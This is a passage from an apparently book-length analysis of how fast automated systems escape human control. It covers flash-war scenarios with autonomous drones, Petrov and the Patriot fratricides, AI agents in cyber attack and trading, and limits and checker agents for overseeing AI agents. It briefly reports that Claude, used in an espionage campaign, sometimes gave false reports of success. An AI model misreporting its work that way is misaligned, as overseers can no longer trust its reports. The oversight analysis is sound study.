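Some of the delay protects defendants. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* notes that an indictment contains only allegations, and that the presumption of innocence requires the court and prosecutors to take certain steps. Those steps take time and can change the result. The CFTC had alleged that Sarao made more than $40 million from trading E-minis over five years. In his plea, he admitted to illicit gains of at least $12.8 million.

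A verdict within weeks of the Flash Crash might also have blamed the wrong person. Researchers later concluded that Sarao's orders were very unlikely to have caused it, and they still disagree about how much the mutual fund's sale contributed. At Knight, technicians acted on a reasonable first guess and made the problem worse.

Hearings also give rules legitimacy. Letting government agencies or judges update outdated statutes saves time by leaving out elected lawmakers. Agencies would be much quicker than a legislature, but the legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought they were the wrong choice because they answer less directly to the majority and the industries they regulate can capture them. He preferred judges, although in many countries judges are not supposed to have that power.

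These arguments justify time spent deliberating much better than time spent waiting. Code Red's victims took five weeks to install a patch, and that delay protected nobody's rights. The arguments are also compatible with acting first and holding the hearing afterwards, as the Illinois court did when it froze Sarao's assets before he knew about the case. Regulators did something similar when they adopted the first single-share halts as a trial before they had finished investigating what had happened.

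Acting first can hurt someone who turns out to be innocent, and he can't contest a freeze until it is in place. The freeze is tolerable largely because a judge can lift it. Some systems can't be stopped first and investigated later. Bainbridge's example is an aircraft in flight, which the crew have to keep stable while they work out what is wrong.

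## 2016 to 2026: the fear of a flash war

Since about 2016, some analysts have feared that automated weapons could react to each other as trading programs did in the Flash Crash, with no one able to halt the fighting or undo it afterwards. The exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the crash, and a court could freeze Navinder Sarao's assets before hearing from him, because they had authority over the traders. No one has such authority over countries in a military crisis.

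### From the market to the battlefield

Paul Scharre had led the Pentagon group that drafted its policy on autonomous weapons. In a 2016 report, he judges a weapon partly by its damage potential, meaning the harm it could do after a failure before anyone corrects it. He compares several weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked. The Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours and dives into any enemy radar it finds. The same fault in the targeting software would be more dangerous in a Harpy, because it has far longer to come across a wrong target.

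A Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so launching one amounts to a decision to use force. But a country could send a reusable armed drone to patrol a disputed area during a crisis without having decided to use force. If the drone can choose its own targets, Scharre argues, the country may have left the decision to start the fighting to the drone.

The Flash Crash illustrates what can happen when competitors' automated systems interact. Competitors don't share their algorithms, so they can't test in advance how their systems will affect each other. If one side's system reacts predictably, the other side can deliberately trigger its reactions. Stock market regulators can halt trading, but no comparable authority can pause a war.

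*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) applied the idea to drone swarms. In a severe crisis, two countries might station swarms close to each other. The control software would have a split second to respond to signs of an attack, and a swarm that waited might be destroyed. A glint of sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame, a sudden move or a malfunction could set off fighting.

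Part of Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) is titled "Flash War". He also wrote in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields lack the circuit breakers that protect markets. Writers on AI safety took up the argument too. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a spiral of attacks and counter-attacks, too quick for people to step in, between countries that have automated their defences.

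### An invented encounter

Suppose two countries, North and South, each keep 40 drones over a disputed strait, with 5 km between the two groups. Each drone carries two missiles. Both countries' drones follow the same self-defence rule. When a drone detects a missile launch, it and its nearest neighbour each fire one missile back. Detecting a launch and responding takes one second.

In a hypothetical flash war, the sun glints off one of South's drones, and the software on one of North's drones classifies the flash as a launch. Two of North's drones fire. South's drones detect two launches and fire four missiles, North's fire eight, and the number of missiles keeps doubling every second.

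| Time | What happens | What the commanders know |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A North drone's software classifies the glint as a launch | Nothing |
| 1–7 s | The drones fire all 160 missiles | Nothing |
| 8–14 s | The missiles arrive, and both sides lose most of their drones | An alarm has sounded |
| 20 s | South's shore battery, set to respond if South loses ten drones within a minute, fires at the ship that controls North's drones, 60 km away | They are losing drones |
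| 1 min | The missile is on its way | North's officer reads that South fired first, and South's officer reads that North did |
| 3 min 40 s | The missile hits the ship, which has 150 people aboard | Each side believes that the other attacked |
| 20 min | The fighting has paused | North's engineers find the glint in the recordings |

The drones fire all their missiles before the first one hits anything. Nobody on either side wrote a rule for attacking, and only one sensor reading was wrong. That reading is in North's data, which South can't check. If North admits the mistake, South may suspect a trick, and North's leaders have to admit it while their own sailors are in the water.

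The drones' response rule did as much damage as their speed. If each launch had drawn a single missile in reply only half the time, the exchange would have ended after one missile on average. People still could not have stepped in, but they would hardly have needed to. If the drones had kept the original rule but taken a minute to respond each time, the exchange would have lasted seven minutes, and someone would probably have called it off. The 1987 crash followed the same pattern, in which the feedback formula determined whether selling grew and the pace determined who could interrupt it.

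The rule was also quite cautious by military standards. Scharre describes three ways a drone might behave if it loses contact with its controllers. It could attack only targets people had already approved, attack those targets and also shoot in self-defence, or attack any enemy target it came across. He thought limited self-defence might be justified. North's and South's drones did no more than that, but both sides had the same permission, and each side's defence looked like an attack to the other.

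### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. The system's satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds.

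People often cite this as proof that a person must stay in the loop, and it is good evidence that a person can contribute knowledge that a warning system lacks. The computer reported five missiles, and Petrov asked why anyone would start a nuclear war with so few. Unlike the officers in the strait, he had time to ask, because a long-range ballistic missile takes up to about 30 minutes to arrive. Altmann and Sauer say that such flight times also allowed people to double-check the other false alarms of the Cold War. One of these came from a training tape that someone had accidentally fed into a warning system.

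Petrov acted on his guess without verifying it. An officer who followed the rules would have passed the warning on, and nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done with it. Scharre points out that even a telephone call to Washington might not have helped, since the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one. A single case that ended well can't show how often people in Petrov's position would doubt the machine.

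### The Patriot batteries

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries twice shot down allied aircraft. People were present on both occasions.

In the first, a battery's software classified a British Tornado jet as a missile that homes in on radars. A separate electronic system should have identified the plane as friendly, but it worked badly, as it often had in training. The battery needed a person's approval to fire, and the operator gave it. The two men on board the jet died. Army researchers blamed "automation bias", uncritical trust in a machine's output.

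The second shootdown came on 2 April. After the first, crews kept the batteries on standby so that they could not fire automatically. A battery then showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, and the operator brought the system to "ready" to prepare for it. Because the battery was in automatic firing mode, this was equivalent to an order to fire. The battery's missile hit an American F/A-18 nearby and killed its pilot. Investigators never established why it had turned towards that plane.

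The first operator could have refused the shot but didn't, while the second didn't know he was approving one. Speed played some part, because a crew that believes a missile is heading towards it feels it has little time for doubts. But a person who trusts the display would probably have approved the first shot even with an extra minute to think. The second case closely resembles Wiener's patient with locomotor ataxia, since the controls worked but the operator lacked the information to use them properly.

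People did limit the damage afterwards. Scharre argues that an unsupervised Patriot would probably have kept shooting at friendly planes, because the conditions that caused the first mistake were likely to recur. The day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar. The fighting between these two parts of the same force went no further because both answered to the same command, whereas North and South have no common command.

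The Patriot's record also shows why a small error rate can be misleading. Two of its 11 engagements in the invasion hit friendly aircraft, but 60 batteries were operating while allied planes flew 41,000 sorties, so the batteries probably had millions of chances to make a mistake. Over 2 million chances, a weapon that is wrong once in 10,000 times would make 200 mistakes. Most of these would be accidents to apologise for in peacetime, but during a crisis one might be enough to start the exchange in the strait.

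### War games

No country has fought a flash war, so researchers have simulated one. RAND, an American research organisation, ran a war game for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues. The players fought a non-nuclear conflict with crewed and uncrewed forces, and could choose how much autonomy to give their systems.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. They also changed the autonomy settings to show how determined they were. This is worrying, because giving weapons more freedom removes slack just when a false alarm would do most harm. The researchers thought that machines would be worse than people at reading an opponent's signals, especially signals meant to calm things down.

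RAND described the work as exploratory. A single game can show that people will make these choices and that trouble can follow, but not how likely the trouble is or whether slower forces would have done better with the same players.

A larger set of games came out differently. In early 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, ran crisis simulations as a randomised trial, varying how much AI the players thought a rival power had. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, this had no observable effect on strategy, and players still combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The trial was better designed than RAND's games, but both results could easily be right. CSIS tested whether a rival's AI changes what leaders decide to do, whereas the fear of a flash war is about what happens before leaders decide anything.

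### Fear of losing quickly

The political scientist Michael Horowitz published "When Speed Kills" in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* in 2019. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises a talk on the same work, in which he drew on security studies and military history to ask how autonomous weapons could affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. He focused on two features of these weapons, their greater speed and the reduced human control over battlefield decisions.

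Speed can make a crisis more dangerous even if every weapon does exactly what its commander wants. At a seminar described in NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz said that fighting at machine speed could let a country win a war sooner or make it lose sooner. A government that might be beaten within a day has a reason to strike first, or to threaten nuclear retaliation while it still can. People make that decision, perhaps after hours of discussion, but the speed of the weapons influences it before any are fired.

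He also said that leaders are more likely to automate parts of their nuclear forces if they doubt that those forces would survive a first strike. On this account, banning such automation would not remove its cause. *By 2040, artificial intelligence could upend nuclear stability* (2018), a summary of an earlier RAND paper, describes AI-controlled doomsday machines as unlikely and the greater danger as AI encouraging people to take enormous risks.

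### How far the analogy holds

War looks worse than a market most obviously because it has no referee, but also because nobody can cancel a sinking the way an exchange can cancel a trade. The Flash Crash was largely over within half an hour because buyers found that nothing had happened to the companies, but in the strait, people from both countries have died by then.

Several other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. A trading program normally has permission to trade all day, while most weapons are usually unarmed, in storage or under orders not to fire. Governments can also keep weapons separate from the authority to use them. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a report by CNA, an American research organisation that works for the military, similarly argues that common fears about autonomous weapons overlook the larger process through which armed forces decide to use force,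 and that the real risk is low.

That process protects people only while governments maintain it. During a crisis they move weapons forward and loosen the rules, as RAND's players did, and they may misunderstand what they are permitting. *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an article in a US Air Force journal, warns that politicians and commanders could have different ideas of what an autonomous weapon can do, since few people agree on what counts as one. The Patriot operator on 2 April similarly misunderstood his own battery.

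Physical movement is also slow. A program can sell a billion dollars' worth of futures without moving anything, but a ship takes days to cross an ocean. The two groups of drones could use up their missiles within seven seconds because they were already 5 km apart. After that, the next shot took more than three minutes to arrive, and anything larger would have taken hours. So the automatic phase of a flash war would probably be short and local unless countries had stationed many weapons within reach of each other. Keeping the drone groups 100 km apart would have been a simple safeguard.

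Distance offers much less protection in cyberspace and in space. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw the strongest case for machines acting on machines in these two domains (cited in slides by Scharre, 2018). An automated exchange in either could also spread to slower weapons. If one country's cyber defences accidentally disabled part of another's nuclear warning system, the other country's leaders might think an attack had begun.

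Leaders can also escalate without machines, and they usually have. In a study for the US Air Force, RAND concluded that when a single new technology contributes to a failure of deterrence, it is typically an enabling factor and rarely the main cause. The danger was greatest when several technologies together aggravated the familiar causes of war. The ship in the strait fits this description, since two countries on good terms would probably have settled the matter with an inquiry and compensation, while two that expected a war might well have gone to war over it.

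By 2016, at least 30 countries had air or missile defences that could fire without waiting for a person's approval, and none of these systems had started a war. But they mostly defend a ship or a base against incoming missiles, so they rarely face another automated system that shoots back. Their safe record is therefore weak evidence of how two swarms would behave when each can respond to the other.

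### A person on one side only

The usual proposal for preventing a flash war is to require a person to approve each shot. Scharre compares that person to a circuit breaker, because one mistaken shot can't lead directly to the next. Critics reply that if only one side adopts the requirement, it merely delays the escalation. The encounter in the strait shows when each argument holds.

Suppose South requires an officer to approve each volley, and each approval takes ten seconds. If she approves every one, the two sides run out of missiles after 37 seconds instead of seven, ignoring any drones lost in the meantime. The extra 30 seconds help no one. But if she refuses the first volley, the exchange ends after North has fired two missiles at a glint and South has lost at most two drones. So a single person can break the feedback loop for both sides if that person is willing to refuse, as Petrov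 was and the first Patriot operator was not.

If the attack were real and North fired all 80 missiles at once, they would reach South's drones after about seven seconds, before the officer had approved anything. South would lose its whole force because it had kept a person in the loop, so its commanders would be tempted to remove her from the loop. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, acknowledged this pressure in March 2016. Altmann and Sauer quote him as saying that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines, but might have to reconsider how to compete if a rival was more willing to do so.

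Countries are therefore under pressure to remove the person because they fear a real attack, but keeping her helps when the alarm is false. Which matters more depends on how often each occurs, and false alarms have been much more common, at least between nuclear powers. A country can also protect itself in ways that don't require a fast reply. If South kept half its drones out of range, it could wait for the officer's answer because it would still have drones left to respond with. Nuclear powers put missiles on submarines for much the same reason.

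### Approvals in twenty seconds

Formal approval can also lose its meaning when the people giving it are not under attack. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it scored residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Intelligence officers told Abraham they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, often just to check that the person was a man. The military disputed his account, saying that it did not use AI to identify militants, that its systems were only tools for analysts, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

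If the officers were right, a person authorised every strike, but with little understanding of the target and almost no judgement. Twenty seconds is plenty of time to react to a signal, but not to find out whether someone belongs to an armed group.

The officers hurried because the list was long, not because the weapon was fast. Unlike with an incoming missile, an hour's delay would have made little difference to anyone's safety for most of the people on the list. Checking 1,000 names takes under six hours at 20 seconds each, and 500 hours at half an hour each. An army has to choose between striking as fast as a machine can produce names and checking each name carefully, so this speed gap was largely the result of a decision about how many targets to attack. Slower software would have helped only by shortening the list. More officers, or a rule on the minimum time for each case, would have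 dealt with the problem more directly.

*Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia-style entry on autonomous weapons, treats the difference between weapons with a human on the loop and those with none as a matter of degree, because people monitor and react so much more slowly than the machine.

### Geneva and the Pentagon

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to spend up to two more years on talks about new rules, but they made no firm commitment to adopt any and left open whether the rules would be legally binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, opposed them (The News International, *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules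 within two years*, 2026). The diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Even so, support for some kind of law has grown a great deal since 2017, when only 19 governments were calling for a ban.

Much of the discussion concerns human judgement, and rules based on it could miss the flash-war problem. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) reports that the Geneva expert group asks for "context-appropriate human judgment" in its text, and that more and more people accept that this judgement can come before a weapon is deployed. North and South would both have passed that test, because their officers had thought about the self-defence rule and approved it in advance. But the officers had not considered how it would work against an opponent with the same rule, and they could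 hardly have done so without knowing the opponent's rule.

An agreement could address this by keeping swarms apart or by forbidding automated attacks on nuclear forces. Altmann and Sauer doubted that any country with such weapons would accept the loss of capability under either rule. They preferred a complete ban, which would be harder to verify than a limit on missiles because autonomy is a matter of software, and a country could switch it off for an inspection and back on within minutes. They suggested instead that weapons carry sealed recorders, which would store the sensor data and the commands from human operators for investigators to examine after a suspected violation. A recorder would not have helped during the seven seconds in the strait. But if South had trusted the recording, it could have seen the glint for itself, which might have kept the two countries from going any further.

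The United States is expanding its use of these weapons. On 30 September 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the American military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Its job will be to advance autonomous and robotic systems across the armed services. Two months later an internal memo set deadlines for getting it ready (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

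American policy still requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that this is difficult because a military system may act faster than a commander can intervene, without communications, and alongside the systems of allies. A single command could test how American systems behave around each other, which might have prevented the fight between the F-16 and the Patriot. It can't run such tests with an opponent's systems. The command is due to start work in late 2027, when the talks in Geneva may still be going on.

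## 2016 to 2026: automated attack, defence and trading by AI agents

No country has fought a flash war, but in August 2016 seven computers attacked each other for nine hours without human control in the final of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, held in a Las Vegas hotel. The contest was the first public test of whether machines could defend software at machine speed. DARPA had also funded the first computer emergency response team after the Morris worm.

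Mike Walker, who managed DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, argued at its launch that experts could take months to get a repair to every user after an attack had begun. The agency's *Cyber Grand Challenge Portal Info* quotes his view that only fully automated systems could keep up.

### Machines against machines

Trail of Bits, a security company that competed, describes the qualifying round in *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015). Each machine had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, all with at least one deliberate flaw. A machine scored points for repairing a flaw, and double if it could also produce an input that crashed the original program. The repaired program had to work almost as well as before. The organisers disqualified any team that helped its machine.

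In the final, each machine had to repair its own copies of programs that nobody had analysed before, while looking for flaws it could exploit in its opponents' copies. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, a log of the event, lists 96 rounds, about one every six minutes. Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won. In DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), Walker called the result a "clear proof of principle" for machine-speed defence.

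The organisers had also recreated some famous flaws. Six of the seven machines repaired the one that the Slammer worm exploited in 2003, according to Dark Reading's *Team with Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*. Writing a repair would not have stopped Slammer. One already existed, but most systems lacked it, according to Cromulence's *CROMU 00094*, the description of that challenge. In the contest, each machine controlled the computer it was defending and could install a repair without asking anyone.

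Even in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, repairs carried a risk. One machine, Rubeus, fell to fourth place after a repair slowed down the system it was protecting, according to TechBeacon's *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge recap*. Mayhem was the only machine programmed to weigh that risk before installing a repair.

Mayhem then played against people at DEF CON, a hacking conference in the same city. DARPA (2016) reported that Walker expected it to have an advantage for the first few minutes and finish badly. It came last, behind human teams that were much slower but better at finding the flaws that mattered.

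### The speed of attacks

AI agents have since become far more skilful. In one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, an OpenAI model worked out how an unfamiliar program functioned in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert needed about 12 hours, roughly 70 times as long. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) cites this result and adds that the latest models had completed two long simulated attacks on small company networks, which no earlier model had managed. Nobody was defending those networks, so the tests are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-guarded company.

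In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude to carry out most of the steps in an espionage campaign, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes produced false reports of success, so the attackers had to check its work, and the time they took to do this slowed them down.

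Security vendors have reported gaps of under half a minute between one step of an attack and the next. These vendors sell protection against such attacks, and an ordinary script can carry out some of the steps without any AI. Firms took a median of 14 days to detect an intruder in 2025, which suggests that speeding up an attack by a few seconds makes little difference to most victims.

Attacks already spread at machine speed in 2003, when the Slammer worm doubled every few seconds. But every copy of Slammer sent the same packet, so a single filter could block them all, which was the main advantage of content filtering against worms. An AI agent can try something different on each target. If it does, a filter built from one victim's sample may not protect the next.

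### Finding, repairing and installing

Defenders use the same models to look for flaws before attackers find them. Machines could do this cheaply even before the current generation of AI. Brumley (2018), from the team that built Mayhem, describes running the system on 37,391 programs for the free operating system Debian and finding 13,875 new bugs for 28 cents each.

The newer models find more flaws, and the Bank's July report gives several examples. By 22 May 2026 Anthropic had identified 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and use. The browser maker Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in Firefox in a single month, about 20 times its usual number. The security company Palo Alto Networks normally announces fewer than five flaws a month in its own products, but announced 26 in May.

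Repairs have not kept pace everywhere. Anthropic had told the software's maintainers about 1,596 of its 23,019 candidate flaws, or 7%. Some of the rest were probably false alarms, which someone has to rule out before a busy volunteer spends a day on one. After that, according to the Bank, a firm that uses the software has to judge how serious the flaw is, find out which of its systems contain it, assign the work, test the repair and install it without breaking anything. Old equipment and long approval procedures slow this down.

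AI speeds up the early steps much more than the last ones. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in the speech *Agents of change* that once a supplier publishes a repair, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. AI lets them do this faster too. The table uses invented figures to show the effect on one firm.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
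| Defenders find the flaw | 30 days | 1 day |
| Supplier writes and publishes the repair | 10 days | 1 day |
| Firm tests and installs the repair | 40 days | 40 days |
| Attackers work out the flaw from the repair | 30 days | 1 day |
| Time from discovery work to installation | 80 days | 42 days |
| Time during which attackers can use the flaw | 10 days | 39 days |

The defenders' whole process now takes about half as long, yet the firm is exposed for almost four times as long. If the firm cut testing and installation to 10 days, it would be exposed for 9 days.

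The number of flaws overstates the work for users, since one update can repair hundreds. Firefox users got 423 fixes by updating their browser, which takes a minute. Updating a bank's old payment system is harder, because a faulty update can take the system down, as an attacker could. In every scenario in the Bank's report, patching increases, and so do the errors it causes. In the best scenario, firms install repairs about as fast as flaws are found. In the worst, attackers soon get hold of strong models and the backlog of known, unrepaired flaws rises sharply.

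On present evidence, AI agents have narrowed the speed gap in finding flaws and widened it in installing repairs.

### Trading agents

In the same speech, on 30 June 2026, Breeden warned that AI agents could amplify price swings in a crisis if they responded in the same way to the same events. She thought it unrealistic to keep a person in the loop for every action. She also said the Bank was exploring whether markets need something like a kill switch, which could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

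So far, trading firms have few autonomous trading agents to switch off. They mostly use autonomous AI for research, coding and other low-risk work, according to the Bank of England's July report. In November, traders told St. Clair (2026) that agents that trade on their own were "a long way off" (*Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*). Traders have an interest in saying so, but the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) from the same month also describes the use of agents in the most important financial functions as limited.

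The committee was also concerned about agents that act for ordinary customers. Many people leave their savings in an account long after another bank has offered a better rate, which gives banks some leeway. If customers' agents checked rates every hour and moved the money, a bank could lose deposits within a day, even though each agent had done what its owner wanted. Some banks have already restricted outside agents' access to accounts.

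Agents built on language models usually take seconds or longer to decide, while the trading programs of 2010 reacted within milliseconds, so the agents would not speed up the fastest trading. They might speed up the slower work of investors who read the news and judge whether a price makes sense. In the Flash Crash, those investors needed several minutes to decide that nothing had happened to the companies. Agents that decided in ten seconds might have narrowed this gap and, unless they all decided to sell, made the crash smaller by buying while prices were still falling.

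### Speed and sameness

Suppose 100 agents each manage a fund, and each has a 10% chance of selling £10 million of shares on a day of bad news. If they decide independently, they sell £100 million on average, usually between £70 million and £130 million, and more than £200 million on fewer than one in 1,000 such days. If they all run the same model on the same instructions and always reach the same decision, the average is the same, but they sell nothing on 90% of such days and £1 billion on the other 10%.

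Between these extremes, the standard deviation of the number of sellers is

σ = √( *n* · *p* · (1 − *p*) · (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) )

where *n* is the number of agents, *p* is the chance that each one sells, and *ρ* is the correlation between any two agents' decisions, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).

| Correlation *ρ* | Standard deviation of total sales |
|---|---|
| 0 | £30 million |
| 0.1 | £99 million |
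| 0.5 | £213 million |
| 1 | £300 million |

Even a correlation of 0.1 more than triples the typical swing. Spreading the money over more agents doesn't help much when their sales are correlated. With 1,000 agents selling £1 million each, the typical swing drops to about £9 million if the agents are independent, but it is still £95 million at a correlation of 0.1.

The formula gives the size of the sale but not its speed, which determines how long buyers have to respond. A £1 billion sale spread over a month might pass unnoticed, while the same sale in one second could leave the market without buyers. Slowing the agents down would give buyers more time but would not make the agents any less similar. The portfolio insurers of 1987 were much slower than today's programs, but they still sold together because they followed similar models.

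Johnson and colleagues' model of very short crashes suggested that programs under time pressure have to be simple, and therefore end up alike. Language models could become alike for a different reason, since a few companies supply most of them. Buying from different suppliers might not be enough to prevent shared failures, however. In the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), industry and academic experts noted that systems built on different models can fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure. Some also asked whether AI agents posed any risk that ordinary trading algorithms did not. Others answered that AI is less predictable and may operate at a larger scale.

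Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has also raised the possibility that trading agents could collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier worries more about understanding than speed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), he argues that AI agents can learn how people think, while people may be unable, even in principle, to grasp how the agents decide. If he is right, slowing the agents down would help only a little, because people could need unlimited time to understand a problem. He proposes keeping some markets separate so that people have a fallback. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, similarly classify markets for agents by how easily their effects pass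 into the human economy. In Perrow's terms, both the proposal and the classification concern how tightly the agents are coupled to everyone else.

### Project Logos

Nobody knows how closely correlated real trading agents would be. The Bank of England told Parliament in an April 2026 letter that it was testing for "herding" by AI agents, which may help to measure this. It also denied that it had taken a wait-and-see approach (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

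The experiment, Project Logos, is a joint effort by the Bank, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. The researchers are building a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers, deciding how to divide money between assets, alongside managers that follow fixed rules. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the researchers will compare how the two kinds respond to information and constraints, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less alike. A summary slide from *Project Logos* also lists plans to put the market under stress and try out interventions.

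The comparison with rule-following managers is the most useful part of the design. Rule-based investors already herd, as they did in 1987, so it isn't enough to show that language models do too. But the project mainly tests whether the models act alike. Dividing a portfolio between assets is a slow decision, so the results may have little bearing on agents that trade within seconds. A simulated market also needs assumptions about how far each sale moves the price, which largely determine whether herding leads to a crash.

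The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and had published no results by then.

### Limits set in advance

If people can't approve every action an agent takes, they can use pre-authorised limits. These usually let the agent take small, easily reversed actions on its own and require a person to approve everything else. Such limits are already common in finance. In an October 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of respondents said they used agents that could act within set restrictions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

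Suppose a parcel company runs 400 computers through the night. At 2 a.m. an intruder takes over one of them, and the number the intruder controls at first doubles every 10 minutes. The engineer on call needs 70 minutes to respond. By then the intruder controls about 100 computers, according to the logistic equation from the section on worms. Each takes 16 hours to rebuild, so the company loses about 1,600 hours of computer time.

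The company could let an AI agent disconnect a suspicious computer immediately. If the alarm is false, the company loses the use of that computer for 70 minutes, until the engineer arrives and reconnects it. The company could also let the agent shut down the whole network, but a false alarm would then disconnect all 400 computers for 70 minutes, a loss of about 470 computer-hours.

The agent should act without waiting if

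*p* × (cost of waiting in a real attack) > (1 − *p*) × (cost of a false alarm)

where *p* is the share of alarms that are real. This assumes that acting at once stops the attack.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of waiting in a real attack | Worth automating if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one computer | 1.2 hours | 1,600 hours | More than 1 alarm in 1,400 is real |
| Shut down the network | 470 hours | 1,600 hours | More than 23% of alarms are real |

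If one alarm in 50 is real, the agent should disconnect single computers by itself and ask the engineer before shutting down the network. The agent is equally fast and accurate in both cases, but shutting down the network by mistake does more harm than disconnecting one computer by mistake.

The company also requires the agent to stop after 20 disconnections and wait for the engineer. One night a harmless software update makes every computer look suspicious. The agent disconnects 20 and stops, so the company loses 23 hours of computer time instead of 470.

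### Where limits fail

People can only set limits for cases they have thought of. Suppose an attacker gets in through a software supplier and takes over 60 of the parcel company's computers at once. The agent disconnects 20, the most it is allowed to, and waits for the engineer. The attacker still controls 40, and by the time the engineer responds, has taken over more than nine in ten of the computers still connected.

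A cap of 100 would have stopped this attack and saved about 5,000 hours. But if harmless updates fool the agent once a month, the company loses an extra 1,120 hours a year under the higher cap. If it expects one such attack in ten years, it would lose over twice as many hours to the higher cap as it would save. Counting hours alone therefore favours the lower cap, but a company can survive many short interruptions more easily than the loss of nearly all its computers in one night. The right cap depends on which of these the managers fear more, which an agent can't decide for them.

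A limit on each firm also doesn't limit their combined sales. The 100 funds in the earlier example could each obey a £10 million limit and still sell £1 billion between them. The Financial Policy Committee said more generally that actions each firm intends can together destabilise the market. A market-wide limit would address this, and exchanges already have one in their trading halts.

Automatic brakes can also do harm when they work as designed. Members of the Bank's expert group worried that using a kill switch to shut off a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system. Even if someone later restores the payments, a worker whose rent was due that morning has already missed it. So whether an action is reversible depends on how long it lasts and who is relying on the system in the meantime. An attacker who knows the rules can also trigger the brakes. If the parcel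 company's agent disconnects any computer that behaves oddly, an intruder can stop deliveries by making the dispatch computers behave oddly.

Someone also has to review the actions that wait for approval. If the agent sends the engineer 300 requests a night and each needs three minutes, she has 15 hours of work. She will either fall behind or start approving requests without reading them, as the Israeli officers reportedly did with their list of targets, and unread approvals would let the agent do almost everything it asks to do.

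Other agents can check the requests quickly enough to keep up, but they may share the first agent's blind spots. If one checking agent misses 5% of harmful actions, two that err independently would both miss only 0.25%, while two copies of the same model that make identical mistakes would still miss 5%. The parcel company could lower that figure by using checkers from different suppliers, although the Bank's experts noted that different models can still have weaknesses in common.

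A cap on disconnections is much cruder than a checking agent because it applies whether or not an alarm is real. But a few lines of ordinary software can enforce the cap, and the agent it limits can't persuade that software to make an exception.

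## 2019 to 2025: automated failures that were slow, and outages that were fast

Limits on an AI agent give its supervisors more time, but the British Post Office and the Australian government had years to respond to faulty automated systems, and both let the harm continue. These failures should have been easy to stop if speed were the main reason people lose control of machines. A faulty software update in July 2024 and a wave of forced cryptocurrency sales in October 2025 were both fast failures, but only the second had a positive feedback loop.

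### Horizon

In September 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Postmasters ran many of these branches under contract, and the standard contract made them responsible for any shortfall, according to the House of Lords Library (2024).

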